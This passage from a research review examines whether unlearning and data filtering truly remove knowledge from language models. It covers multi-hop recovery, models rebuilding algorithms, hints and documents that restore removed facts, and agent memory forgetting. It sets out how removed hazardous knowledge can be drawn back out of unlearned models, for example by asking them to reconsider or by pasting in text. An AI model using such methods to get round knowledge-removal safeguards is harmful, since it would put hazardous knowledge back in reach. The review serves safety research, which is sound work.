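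For each method, Wu and colleagues took the minimal set that it had come closest to removing completely and measured recall, the share of that set it had removed. They also measured accuracy, the share of all other facts that the model still knew. No method achieved 80% on both. The best result with a recall of at least 80% came from gradient ascent on Llama 2, which kept 77% of the other facts, so removing one family relationship also removed nearly a quarter of what else the model had learned about the family. Losses were greatest among facts close to the target. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the relationships.

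The 80% threshold is also generous, because the target still follows from the remaining facts unless a method removes every fact in at least one minimal set. The test checks only whether the model knows the supporting facts, not whether it can combine them. This is the right test if the worry is a person who collects the facts and does the reasoning, but it may overstate what a weak model would work out for itself.

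### Cutting the supporting paths

Removing every supporting fact is wasteful when a few would do. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, propose a method called DUMIC that looks for a cheaper set:

1. Ask the model for facts about the target's subject, then about each new name that comes up, until the chain reaches the target's object. A tool that decodes the model's middle layers adds names that the model represents internally but does not write.
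2. Use a language model to judge whether the facts along each path really imply the target. Discard paths that fail, or that contain facts the original model doesn't reliably know.
3. Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, counting the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of removing it. Unlearn these facts together with the target, using an existing method such as NPO.

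In the Tarnol example, the paths lead from Tarnol to salt water through calcin, Seagrip, or both. If the model's confidence is 40% in fact 4, 80% in fact 2 and 90% in each of the others, the facts with the lowest total confidence that block every path when removed are facts 2 and 4, with a total of 1.2. But confidence is a crude measure of what is lost by removing a fact, because a model may be unsure of a fact that many people need.

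Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on 100 facts about relations between characters in the Harry Potter books, choosing the facts with the most supporting paths. The table shows results for NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set. The path score is 1 if the model now gets at least one fact wrong on every path, with partial credit for reduced confidence. "Nearby facts" is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

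| Model | Facts removed | Path score | Nearby facts | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| | targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| | targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| | targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| | targets and DUMIC's selection | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

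In Qwen, DUMIC broke most of the paths and did much less damage than removing every supporting fact, but it was less effective in Gemma. Removing every supporting fact from Gemma with plain gradient ascent changed every nearby answer and reduced the reasoning score to zero, while DUMIC's selection kept 91% of the nearby answers.

The path score may overstate how complete the removal is, because it is an average over paths and a single intact path is enough to recover the target. In Gemma, DUMIC's search found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a fuller map of the books found 2,794. Removal also became less effective as the list of targets grew. In Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A developer trying to remove a whole hazardous subject would have far more than 200 targets.

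Wang and colleagues also tried training a small add-on instead of all of Qwen's weights. When they removed only the targets this way, three of the five methods made the model more confident in the supporting facts overall. A developer who checked only the target answers would not have noticed this increase.

### Questions that combine several facts

Deep unlearning works backwards from a target to the facts that support it. Most tests with multi-hop questions, which take two or more facts to answer, instead use the removed fact as a step towards another answer. For example, someone might ask whether Tarnol is suitable for a pier. A correct answer suggests that the model can still reach the fact about salt water, but doesn't show whether it kept that fact or worked it out from others.

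In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built a benchmark of this kind from public databases of facts. A question may require finding a film's director and then the director's country. They trained the models to unlearn only the direct questions and kept the others for testing. Their method, NEDS, combines NPO with ordinary training on ten neighbouring facts, so that the model forgets the target without losing the facts around it. The forgetting scores below run from 0, if the model's answer contains every word of the correct answer, to 1, if it contains none. The last column shows how well the model still answers questions about unrelated facts.

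| Llama 3 (8B) | Forgetting, direct | Forgetting, multi-hop | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| ICU, which works through the prompt | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO's forgetting carried over only partly to multi-hop questions. NEDS seems to solve the problem with few side effects, but its perfect score is suspicious, because a model that had merely lost the facts would sometimes guess a director's country correctly. The NEDS model never refused to answer, so it may have learned to avoid the right words or to write something irrelevant. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases from ignorance. The results for a second model, Mistral-7B, are even harder to interpret, because its multi-hop forgetting score was already 0.58 before any unlearning.

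GONE's multi-hop questions follow simple chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of reasoning in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. The table shows the percentage by which Llama 3.1 (8B)'s accuracy fell after unlearning, with invented Tarnol questions as illustrations. A negative number means the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning. Attention shifting trains the model to pay less attention to important words in the forget set.

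| Reasoning | Tarnol example | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Which liquid ruins Tarnol? | 72 | 72 | 22 | 6 |
| Chain | Is Tarnol suitable for a pier? | 83 | 61 | 33 | −16 |
| General rule | Glues that fail at sea need a warning. Does Tarnol? | 77 | 63 | 7 | −55 |
| Another name | What ruins the glue with Tarnol's product number? | 69 | 60 | 82 | 62 |
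| Shared property | What ruins both Tarnol and Seagrip? | 75 | 44 | 88 | 73 |
| Elimination | The tin warns against petrol, acetone and what else? | 33 | 31 | 81 | 71 |
| Working backwards | A joint survived a year at sea. Could it be Tarnol? | 89 | 27 | 11 | −44 |

A tester who used only direct questions and chains would misjudge what these models could still answer. After NPO, accuracy fell by 72% on direct questions but by only 27% on questions that require working backwards. After RMU, the model still answered most direct questions as before but failed most of those that used another name.

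Some of this variation may come from how easy the questions are to guess. An elimination question rules out several answers, and a yes-or-no question can be guessed correctly half the time, so accuracy can't fall very far even if the knowledge has gone. Qian and colleagues have no comparison model that never learned the facts, and they acknowledge that their questions, which language models wrote, may contain shortcuts.

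Here too, the method that produced the most thorough forgetting also weakened general reasoning. PALU, which makes the model uncertain about the opening words of an answer, achieved 93% forgetting on the Wikidata questions in Llama but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. RMU kept 99% of the reasoning score but removed little of the target knowledge.

### Evidence scattered across many texts

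A model can also learn a fact that appears in none of its training text. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a language model on distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. Models trained on input-output pairs from a simple function, such as x + 14, could write down the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns.

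Removing a minimal set of facts would not stop a model from working out an answer from a pattern across many records. Suppose a thousand sales records never mention salt water but show that boatyards return Tarnol, a glue, far more often than furniture makers do. No single record implies that the glue fails in salt water, and deleting any one of them would hardly change the pattern. To hide it, the developer would have to remove a large share of the records or the information about who the customers were. A filter for hazardous terms would find nothing to remove.

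Later work has found related effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure code could state that they write insecure code, and a model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names behaved as if it lived in that century. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an earlier case in which a model trained on descriptions of a fictional German-speaking chatbot answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) distinguishes finding a pattern in training examples from using facts learned earlier to explain those examples.

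These results make it plausible that a filtered model could infer what the filter removed, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers put the clues into small, concentrated training sets, whereas clues to a hazardous fact may be spread thinly over billions of unrelated texts. The experiments also didn't remove a fact and then test whether the model would infer it.

### Whether better reasoning weakens removal

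Barez and colleagues argue that models can rebuild removed knowledge from harmless knowledge. If so, removal should offer less protection as models get better at reasoning. The effect depends heavily on whether the model can write out its reasoning before answering.

Small models are bad at combining facts without writing out the steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them this way, but could sometimes combine one with a real fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that such failures may occur because a model retrieves the linking item (calcin in the Tarnol case) but fails to use it in its later layers. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat chance on a very simple two-step question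 about birth years, even though the prompt contained all the facts.

Larger models are better at combining facts to reach an answer. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. The unlearning experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion weights may therefore underestimate what a leading model could deduce from the same facts.

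A model that may write out its reasoning doesn't need to combine facts silently. It can write that Tarnol contains calcin and that calcin dissolves in salt water, then draw the conclusion. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model can also combine silent and written reasoning, since taking two silent steps for each written one could let it reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

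*GUARD* (2026) and *LEMUR* (2026) both warn that unlearning only the final answer can leave the fact exposed in the model's written reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that one attempt to remove facts from both the answer and the reasoning was incomplete. Another method made the models repeat themselves endlessly on at least 95% of prompts about the forgotten material. When a removed fact appears in the reasoning, it is evidence of surviving knowledge rather than deduction, unless the written steps show the model working the fact out from others.

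Some evidence also suggests that larger models are not always harder to make forget. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that unlearning left similar amounts of the target knowledge in models of different sizes, and larger models kept more of their other abilities. In the family experiment, gradient ascent, NPO and one other method generally worked better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger model captures the connections between facts better, so removing one fact affects the others.

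These findings are compatible with Barez and colleagues' argument because they concern how well a method removes the facts it targets, whereas better reasoning matters when supporting facts remain. A larger model also usually knows more, so it may have more ways to reach the same conclusion. The argument is therefore strongest against removing only the hazardous answer. It is weaker against also removing enough of the facts that support it, though doing so removes more harmless knowledge.

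### Asking a model to rediscover what it lost

Some researchers want models to rebuild removed knowledge, as a test of whether they can make discoveries. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known scientific result together with everything that leads to it, including rewordings, intermediate results and chains of reasoning. The tester would then give the model basic principles and tools and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden tests would check whether it had succeeded. The paper contains no experiments.

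It is hard to decide how much knowledge to remove. A theorem follows from its axioms, so deep unlearning in Wu and colleagues' sense would require removing some of the axioms too, to stop the model deriving the theorem from them. Yang avoids this by allowing the model certain axioms and tools, but the result then depends on which intermediate steps the tester counts as part of the forgotten knowledge.

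Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, ran a version of this test on 20 well-known algorithms. For each algorithm, they trained three models to give readable answers that revealed nothing about it. After this training, the models revealed nothing in 90% to 96% of their answers to questions about the algorithm. The researchers then gave the models programming problems that required a solution as efficient as the algorithm. The models could run their code and get feedback on failed attempts.

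Before unlearning, the two models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma 4 (12B), could solve almost all the problems. Afterwards, they succeeded in 30% and 35% of attempts respectively, while a Qwen model that does not reason at length before answering succeeded in 7%. There were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without a hint. The models rediscovered simple algorithms most easily. Qwen3-4B-Thinking rediscovered Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, in 56% of attempts. No model rediscovered the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method of searching text, which Yang had suggested as a first test.

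A success doesn't prove that a model reinvented an algorithm, since unlearning may have left some memory of it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit on these models' ability to reinvent algorithms. A failure might result from damage done by unlearning, which lowered Gemma's score on a mathematics exam from 82% to 68%. But when the researchers explained an algorithm step by step, Gemma succeeded in 73% of attempts, so it could usually still write the program once it had the idea.

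The experiment also removed less than Yang proposed, because it targeted questions about each algorithm rather than everything that leads to it. Even so, the models failed to rebuild many of the algorithms, which suggests that removal protects better when rebuilding the knowledge takes an original idea than when it takes two obvious steps, as with calcin. This protection may not last. The models had at most 12 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues point out that AI systems such as AlphaEvolve have already found algorithms better than the best human designs for some tasks.

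### When the reasoning never names the topic

Unawareness may not stop these deductions, because a model often doesn't have to think of the removed fact to reach its consequences. A model that has never considered whether salt water harms Tarnol might still check the ingredients of each glue when someone asks for one to use on a hull. It would find calcin in Tarnol, recall that calcin dissolves in salt water, and recommend another glue, without ever stating that Tarnol fails in salt water.

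Zhao and colleagues prevented four models from writing the name of each algorithm while they worked, without changing the models' weights. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, so the names evidently helped the models retrieve what they knew. But the models still solved at least one version of the problem for 92.5% of the algorithms, compared with 98.8% before. They could describe the method in other words or go straight to writing the code.

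A model may still represent an algorithm internally after its name is blocked, so blocking the name doesn't necessarily make the model unaware of the algorithm. The programming problems also specified exactly what the program had to achieve, which helped the models reach the topic. Someone seeking hazardous knowledge could likewise describe the result they want. Without the names, performance fell most on complicated algorithms and hardly at all on Euclid's simple method for finding the greatest common divisor. Unawareness may therefore help most when the goal gives little indication of how to reach it, but it would do little to hide the weakness of a glue whose label lists calcin.

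## Hints, documents and search tools that bring the topic back

A hint, a pasted document or a web search can bring up a topic that a model would not have raised by itself. What the model can then do with the topic depends on the knowledge it already had.

### A danger the models had not read about

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had an unusual chance to test the effect of a hint. He was one of the authors of a 299-page report that came out in December 2024. It warned that mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, could be catastrophic. No model had seen the report's arguments in training. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes a small experiment he ran before the report became public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

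Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released such bacteria. Esvelt randomly assigned ten to use the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as web search, and the other two to use web search alone. He then questioned Sonnet 3.5 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, himself. He knew about the danger, but tried not to reveal anything that would earn marks. After 15 minutes, he took each model's own summary as its answer. Sonnet 3.5 extracted the relevant phrases from every answer, and five model instances marked them out of 100 against a rubric based on the report.

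| Source of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Biologists with Sonnet 3.5 and web search | 28.5 |
| Biologists with web search only | 43.5 |
| A 2010 magazine article on a related subject | 36 |
| Sonnet 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 80.2 |
| Haiku 3.5, questioned by Esvelt | 5 |

The difference between the two groups of biologists was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because one group had only two people. The comparison between 28.5 and 80.2 is more interesting because both involved the same model. Sonnet often misled the biologists by asserting early on that the bacteria could not grow, and they mostly accepted this. Esvelt asked the model to reconsider its claims whether or not they were right, and he knew which side issues to ignore. Haiku made a similar mistake and did not correct it, however often he asked it to explain.

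Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages with any new threat of this kind:

1. The model cannot reason about the threat, even with guidance from an expert who knows about it.
2. It can do so with that guidance.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know about it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone with no relevant skills.

He places Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. He adds that the stages have no sharp boundaries between them, and that a new model might skip one.

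### What the guidance changed

Sonnet's behaviour resembles unawareness with the knowledge intact. It could evidently reach most of the right conclusions itself, since Esvelt tried not to supply them, but it did not reach them when the questioner did not know what to look for. Haiku seems to have lacked the knowledge itself, because even a knowledgeable questioner could not draw it out.

The match with the logical notions is loose, though. Every participant's question named mirror bacteria, so Sonnet was aware of the topic but overlooked some considerations that bore on the answer, much as a model might discuss Tarnol and boats at length without thinking of salt water. It also made a false claim, which is closer to disbelieving ignorance than to silence. The report's conclusions were new, so Sonnet had to work them out rather than recall them. Its failure with the biologists may therefore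 have been one of reasoning as much as attention.

Haiku's failure is also ambiguous, because it may have lacked the underlying facts or been unable to combine them. A tester could distinguish these by putting the facts in the prompt and checking whether the model reached the conclusion. Nobody had removed any knowledge from either model, so the experiment tested how capable they were and cannot show what unlearning or filtering would do.

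The second stage still matters for knowledge removal because it shows that a model's unawareness protects a secret only from people who are also unaware of it. Anyone who already suspects that salt water ruins Tarnol can ask about it, even if the model doesn't bring it up.

This is one case, with one expert questioner, twelve participants and an hour's work. Esvelt acknowledges that his questions may have given away information and that the two models may not have received equal help. The subject may also have been unusually hard, because all 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article doubted the danger at first. Esvelt mentions an even smaller trial by a developer, in which another leading model also did not reach the third stage.

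Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. A brief search for repetitions with newer models found only *Can large language models identify novel threats*, a forum post from May 2026 that proposes to question several models about mirror life but contains no results. It also misreports the earlier experiment as showing that models failed even with expert guidance, which was true of Haiku but not of Sonnet.

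Testers can no longer repeat the experiment exactly with most new models. The report has been public for two years, so it may be in a model's training data, and a good answer would then show only that the model can recall it. A tester would need another danger that is still unpublished, or a model trained on data that excludes the report and everything written about it. Esvelt proposes the first option, with biologists testing new models on threats they know of privately. He concedes that it would be hard to recruit these experts for every new model and to keep their tests secure.

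### Supplying the text

A document gives a model more than a hint does, because the document can contain the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use a summary placed in the prompt, and they designed their questions to isolate this effect. An expert should know each answer without the summary, while a non-expert should find the question hard without the summary and trivial with it.

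Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summary, so the text made up for most of what filtering had removed, at least for these questions. But the questions mainly test reading. A model that can find the answer in a paragraph may still be unable to apply it, relate it to other papers or notice that the paragraph is wrong. The test does not measure these abilities, which might depend on background knowledge that the filter removed.

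Circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, stopped even the filtered models from using the summary. Filtering and circuit-breaking together also resisted prompts with worked examples better than filtering alone. None of the defences tested withstood a combination of attacks.

A model that cannot read a passage about its forbidden subject is less useful than an ignorant one. An ignorant boat builder who receives Tarnol's data sheet can learn from it what ruins the glue. A circuit-broken model would keep failing even with the sheet in its prompt, so it couldn't explain the sheet to a repair yard.

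O'Brien and colleagues point out that ordinary ignorance could help a developer that keeps its model's weights private. The developer could connect the model to a library of sensitive documents only when a trusted user logs in, so one filtered model would serve both trusted users and everyone else. This has some of the appeal of a removable module, but it requires a model that can make good use of the documents.

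### Asking the model to think again

Some users supply nothing except doubt. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested what happens when someone questions an unlearned model's answer. They used the WMDP biology questions and two models, Llama 3 (8B) and Zephyr-7B. After the first answer, the tester did one of three things:

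- asked the model to reconsider, without indicating whether it was right;
- told it that a wrong answer was wrong;
- told it so and also removed its first choice from the options.

The table gives results for Llama. The gradient ascent and NPO methods here include ordinary training on a retain set. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model initially got wrong.

| Model | First answer correct | Correct after reconsidering | Changed its answer when told it was wrong | Correct with its first choice removed |
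|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 48.0% | 90.3% | 66.8% |
| NPO | 25.4% | 52.8% | 99.9% | 61.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 17.6% | 36.8% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | – | 33% |

The second column is the most informative, because a request to reconsider contains no information about biology. The NPO model's accuracy doubled when it was asked to reconsider, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The effect was smaller in Zephyr, where the NPO model rose from 25% to 37% and the gradient ascent model from 25% to 33%.

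The last column suggests that little knowledge had been removed. If the original Llama knew 56% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 67% with four options and about 71% with three. Once three options remained, the gradient ascent model correctly answered 67% of the questions it had failed. The original model's figure in that column is lower because the questions it first failed were mainly ones it did not know.

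On MMLU, a general exam, the models trained with gradient ascent and NPO scored between 23% and 30%, while the original models scored 55% and 57%. The unlearned models had apparently lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, which caused their low biology scores. Gu and colleagues' NPO model, which had learned to avoid the first four positions in a list, failed in a similar way. Pan and Wang's results are therefore strong evidence that a low first score can mislead, but they don't show how a carefully unlearned model would respond to doubt.

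RMU did much less general damage, leaving Llama with an MMLU score of 55%, and it also resisted the follow-up questions. Pan and Wang suspect that this resistance comes from rigidity rather than deeper removal, since the model seldom changed its answer even when told it was wrong. But rigidity can't be the whole explanation, because when the model could not repeat its first choice, it was right only 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. The questions therefore recovered little, if any, of the knowledge. Earlier relearning tests restored the knowledge after RMU, which suggests that the model still had it in a form that conversation alone could not bring out.

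Pan and Wang also tried stronger unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO. Less knowledge came back, but the models nearly stopped changing their answers. A boat builder who told such a model that its advice about Tarnol was wrong would get the same advice again.

### What the earlier conversation does

In a second experiment, Pan and Wang placed a conversation before the test question. In it, a simulated user quizzed the model, confirming its correct answers and correcting its wrong ones. The questions were about either hazardous biology or sociology, and were either multiple choice or open-ended. If a model had kept its knowledge of hazardous biology and merely stopped using it, one would expect the biology questions to restore more of its ability to answer than the sociology questions.

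That did not happen in Llama. The table shows the scores of the RMU model and of one NPO model trained with an added penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

| Earlier conversation | NPO, biology test | NPO, MMLU | RMU, biology test | RMU, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 28.4% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Biology, multiple choice | 33.0% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 23.0% |
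| Biology, open questions | 32.4% | 32.9% | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| Sociology, multiple choice | 33.4% | 36.9% | 28.6% | 60.9% |
| Sociology, open questions | 30.6% | 35.2% | 28.0% | 61.2% |

Earlier questions about sociology raised the NPO model's biology score about as much as earlier questions about biology did, and its score on the general exam rose too. The conversation had probably restored some of its general ability to answer questions. In Zephyr, the format of the earlier questions mattered more than their subject. A comparable NPO model's score rose from 25% to 35% after multiple-choice questions on biology but did not improve after open questions on biology.

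By contrast, after hazardous biology came up, the RMU model did not recover the knowledge and scored no better than chance on MMLU, most of which has nothing to do with biology. The meaningless internal activity that RMU produces on hazardous text had evidently spread to the rest of the conversation. If someone removed the Tarnol fact this way, a customer who began by describing a Tarnol joint might then get nonsense in reply to a question about varnish.

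Neither experiment directly tests unawareness, because each test question already brought up its subject. They measured multiple-choice answers from two fairly small models, and Pan and Wang warn that the results may depend on how they worded the follow-up questions.

### Making an agent forget what it has read

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search and keeping notes. If a user mentions once that salt water ruins Tarnol, the agent may copy the fact into a summary of the conversation, a shopping plan and a file of long-term notes.

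Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, ask what it would take to undo this. They define forgetting by comparison with a twin: after the request to forget, the agent must behave as it would if it had never seen the item. The definition concerns the state that builds up while the agent runs, not the model's weights. They write the state after step t as

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

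where oₜ is what the agent observes at that step and F stands for the model and the program around it. Suppose the unwanted item z first arrives at step τ of a session with T steps. The twin makes the same observations except that z is missing. Forgetting is exact if it turns the agent's final state into the twin's.

The agent and its twin are identical before step τ, so everything from those steps can stay. From step τ onwards, every summary and plan may depend on z. Without a way to trace the influence of each word, the only safe course is to return to the state just before z arrived and rerun the rest without it, which takes T − τ + 1 steps. If the fact about salt water arrived at step 15 of 20, the agent has to repeat six steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no exact method can do better in the worst case.

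They compared this replay with simpler approaches in three sets of tasks. The first column below gives the range of results across those sets for a single question related to the task. The second column counts an agent as leaking if at least one of six varied questions brought out the item. The third column covers a case where a user ruled out one of two similar suppliers and then withdrew that preference.

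| Response to the request to forget | Leaks in an ordinary task | Leaks under six questions | Still avoids the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the entry in the agent's memory | 86–100% | not reported | 100% |
| Instruct the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the source but keep the agent's own notes | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay without the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |
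| Restart without the item | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the entry in the agent's memory, which is what many agent programs offer, made no difference. The instruction to forget sometimes looked effective in ordinary tasks but failed completely under varied questioning, and questions about the instruction itself revealed the item in 87% to 100% of cases. This is to be expected, since an instruction to forget something has to name it and so brings the topic back. Such an instruction can at most suppress the item.

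The last column shows an influence that a search for leaked words would miss. No agent stated the withdrawn preference, but those that had only been told to forget it still acted on it every time. An agent that had never heard the preference avoided the supplier in 32% of cases, which is the baseline here. A Tarnol agent could likewise steer every boat owner to another glue without mentioning salt water.

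The twin definition requires only that the message itself have no further effect, not that the agent be ignorant or unaware. An agent that never saw a message about Tarnol might still wonder what salt water does to the glue, or know the answer from pretraining. Replay also cannot undo an email the agent has already sent, and it assumes that the user would have written the same later messages whether or not the agent had seen the original one. Within those limits, replay meets the definition, which unlearning rarely does for weights, because it is practical to rerun part of a session but seldom practical to repeat pretraining.

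### Weights, memory and search together

Yao and colleagues would not object if the agent later looked the fact up again, because its twin might do so too. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, set a stricter goal. They want the target knowledge to be out of reach through the weights, the agent's stored memory and its tools. In their definition, an agent has forgotten if

the highest average recovery over all permitted strategies ≤ ε_f

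and if its performance on everything else falls by no more than a second threshold, ε_r. They even want the agent to unlearn the habit of looking for the information. That would rule out the useful part of ignorance, which is that an ignorant agent can go and find out.

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, AUBench, gives agents a memory and an offline search tool for questions about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. They used three methods to unlearn ten of these authors from two models with about eight billion weights. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words each shared with the right answer.

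Adding memory raised the average score on the authors to be remembered from 35 to 57. In five of six models it also raised the score on the forgotten authors, most of all in a Qwen model, where it rose from 17 to 30. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that memory can restore what unlearning removed. But the paper is inconsistent about what the memory held. It describes records built from a common set of author profiles, while the caption to its first figure indicates that neither the memory nor the search tool contained the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the models can't have looked up the missing facts, and may only have learned from the retrieved notes how such answers are usually worded.

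The search tool lowered the average score from 30 to 13 on forgotten authors and from 35 to 17 on the others. One agent, a Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent, returned nothing for more than half of the questions. Because the agents did badly with the search tool even on authors they remembered, these results can't show whether search would recover a forgotten one. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their scores do not establish resistance to deliberate extraction, which their definition would require.

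### Does an ignorant agent look things up?

In principle, an agent that knows it doesn't know what ruins Tarnol has a reason to search for the answer, while an unaware agent has none. The search would help a boat builder, but it would also help someone the developer wanted to keep the fact from.

Lin and colleagues recorded how often each agent used the search tool, which allows a rough check on the first step. If agents detected the gaps in their knowledge, they should have searched more often for the forgotten authors than for the others.

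| Model and method | Search only: forgotten | Search only: remembered | With memory: forgotten | With memory: remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gradient ascent | 96.0% | 97.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1, ascent with penalty | 96.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 41.5% | 48.5% | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3, gradient ascent | 78.0% | 80.6% | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3, ascent with penalty | 60.5% | 57.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
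| Qwen3, NPO | 73.5% | 76.4% | 43.0% | 11.7% |

With search alone, the agents used the tool about equally often for both groups, so there is no sign that they recognised their ignorance. According to the figure caption, unlearned models replaced the missing facts with fabricated answers. The similar search rates are weak evidence, however, because two of the agents searched almost every time, which leaves little room for a difference, and unlearning had removed little from those two.

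The exception is the last row, where the Qwen model unlearned through NPO, with memory available, searched nearly four times as often for forgotten authors. Perhaps it searched because it detected that its notes did not cover them. If so, it detected a gap in its notes, which is easier than detecting one in its own weights. It also gave an empty answer to 30% of the questions about forgotten authors, so part of the difference may reflect general confusion.

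A better test would give an agent a working search tool and a task in which the removed fact matters but nobody mentions it. None of the experiments above does this. Such a test would also show how unawareness could end by accident. An agent looking for "the best glue for a dinghy" may open a page with a warning against using Tarnol in salt water, without having set out to learn about salt water. In the logic of awareness, that one mention immediately makes the agent aware of the topic. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the topic would then be hard to remove for the rest of the session.

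The evidence that a single mention is enough to bring a topic back for a language model is mostly indirect. A paragraph containing the answer was enough for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but it supplied knowledge as well as the topic. A request to reconsider was often enough for Pan and Wang's models, but the topic had already come up. Esvelt's guidance is closest to a pure hint, but it took 15 minutes of questioning by an expert.

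### Recognising a dangerous request

Knowing about a hazard also helps a model notice when someone is asking about it. Suppose a dishonest dealer asks for help with a new label that presents Tarnol as a marine glue. A model that knows what salt water does to Tarnol can see that boats will come apart. An ignorant model might still ask whether anyone has tested the glue at sea, but an unaware model writes the label without asking.

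Barez and colleagues warn of such blind spots. For example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise or avoid similar flaws in new situations. To stay cautious, a model may therefore need some of the knowledge that its developer wants to remove. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the mirror-bacteria study gives it some support. Haiku insisted that the bacteria could not survive anywhere, and a model with that belief has little reason to be careful when asked to help make them.

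Experiments on offensive language suggest the same conclusion. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which filtering toxic text from the training data made a model worse at identifying toxicity. In its own experiments, adding more posts from the web forum 4chan made the pretrained model more toxic, but after the researchers steered it away from such language, it was less toxic than its counterparts.

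Rathi and Radford found nearly the opposite for medicine, where removing medical tokens made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions. With masking instead of removal, the model refused slightly less often than an unfiltered one, but it still answered ordinary questions. They argue that the two sets of results are compatible because toxic remarks often use words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to distinguish toxic uses of those words from harmless ones. To refuse medical questions, it only has to detect unfamiliar words.

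That explanation is plausible, but it makes the result less reassuring for hazardous knowledge. A developer usually wants a model to help a vaccine researcher and refuse someone planning an attack, and both may use the same technical terms. Telling them apart is closer to judging toxicity than to spotting an unfamiliar subject. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering does not allow fine control over several removed subjects, because their filtered models struggled to distinguish fields within medicine. They did not test whether the models could tell dangerous medical questions from harmless ones.

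The problem is harder still when a request doesn't name its subject. *Can large language models identify novel threats* suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that a capable model may recognise an innocent-looking technical question as a step towards something harmful, while a weaker one answers it. If so, a model that has lost the relevant knowledge may answer it too. This would matter most when the person asking already knows the plan and needs help only with its ordinary parts, because the model's lack of knowledge would not hold them back.

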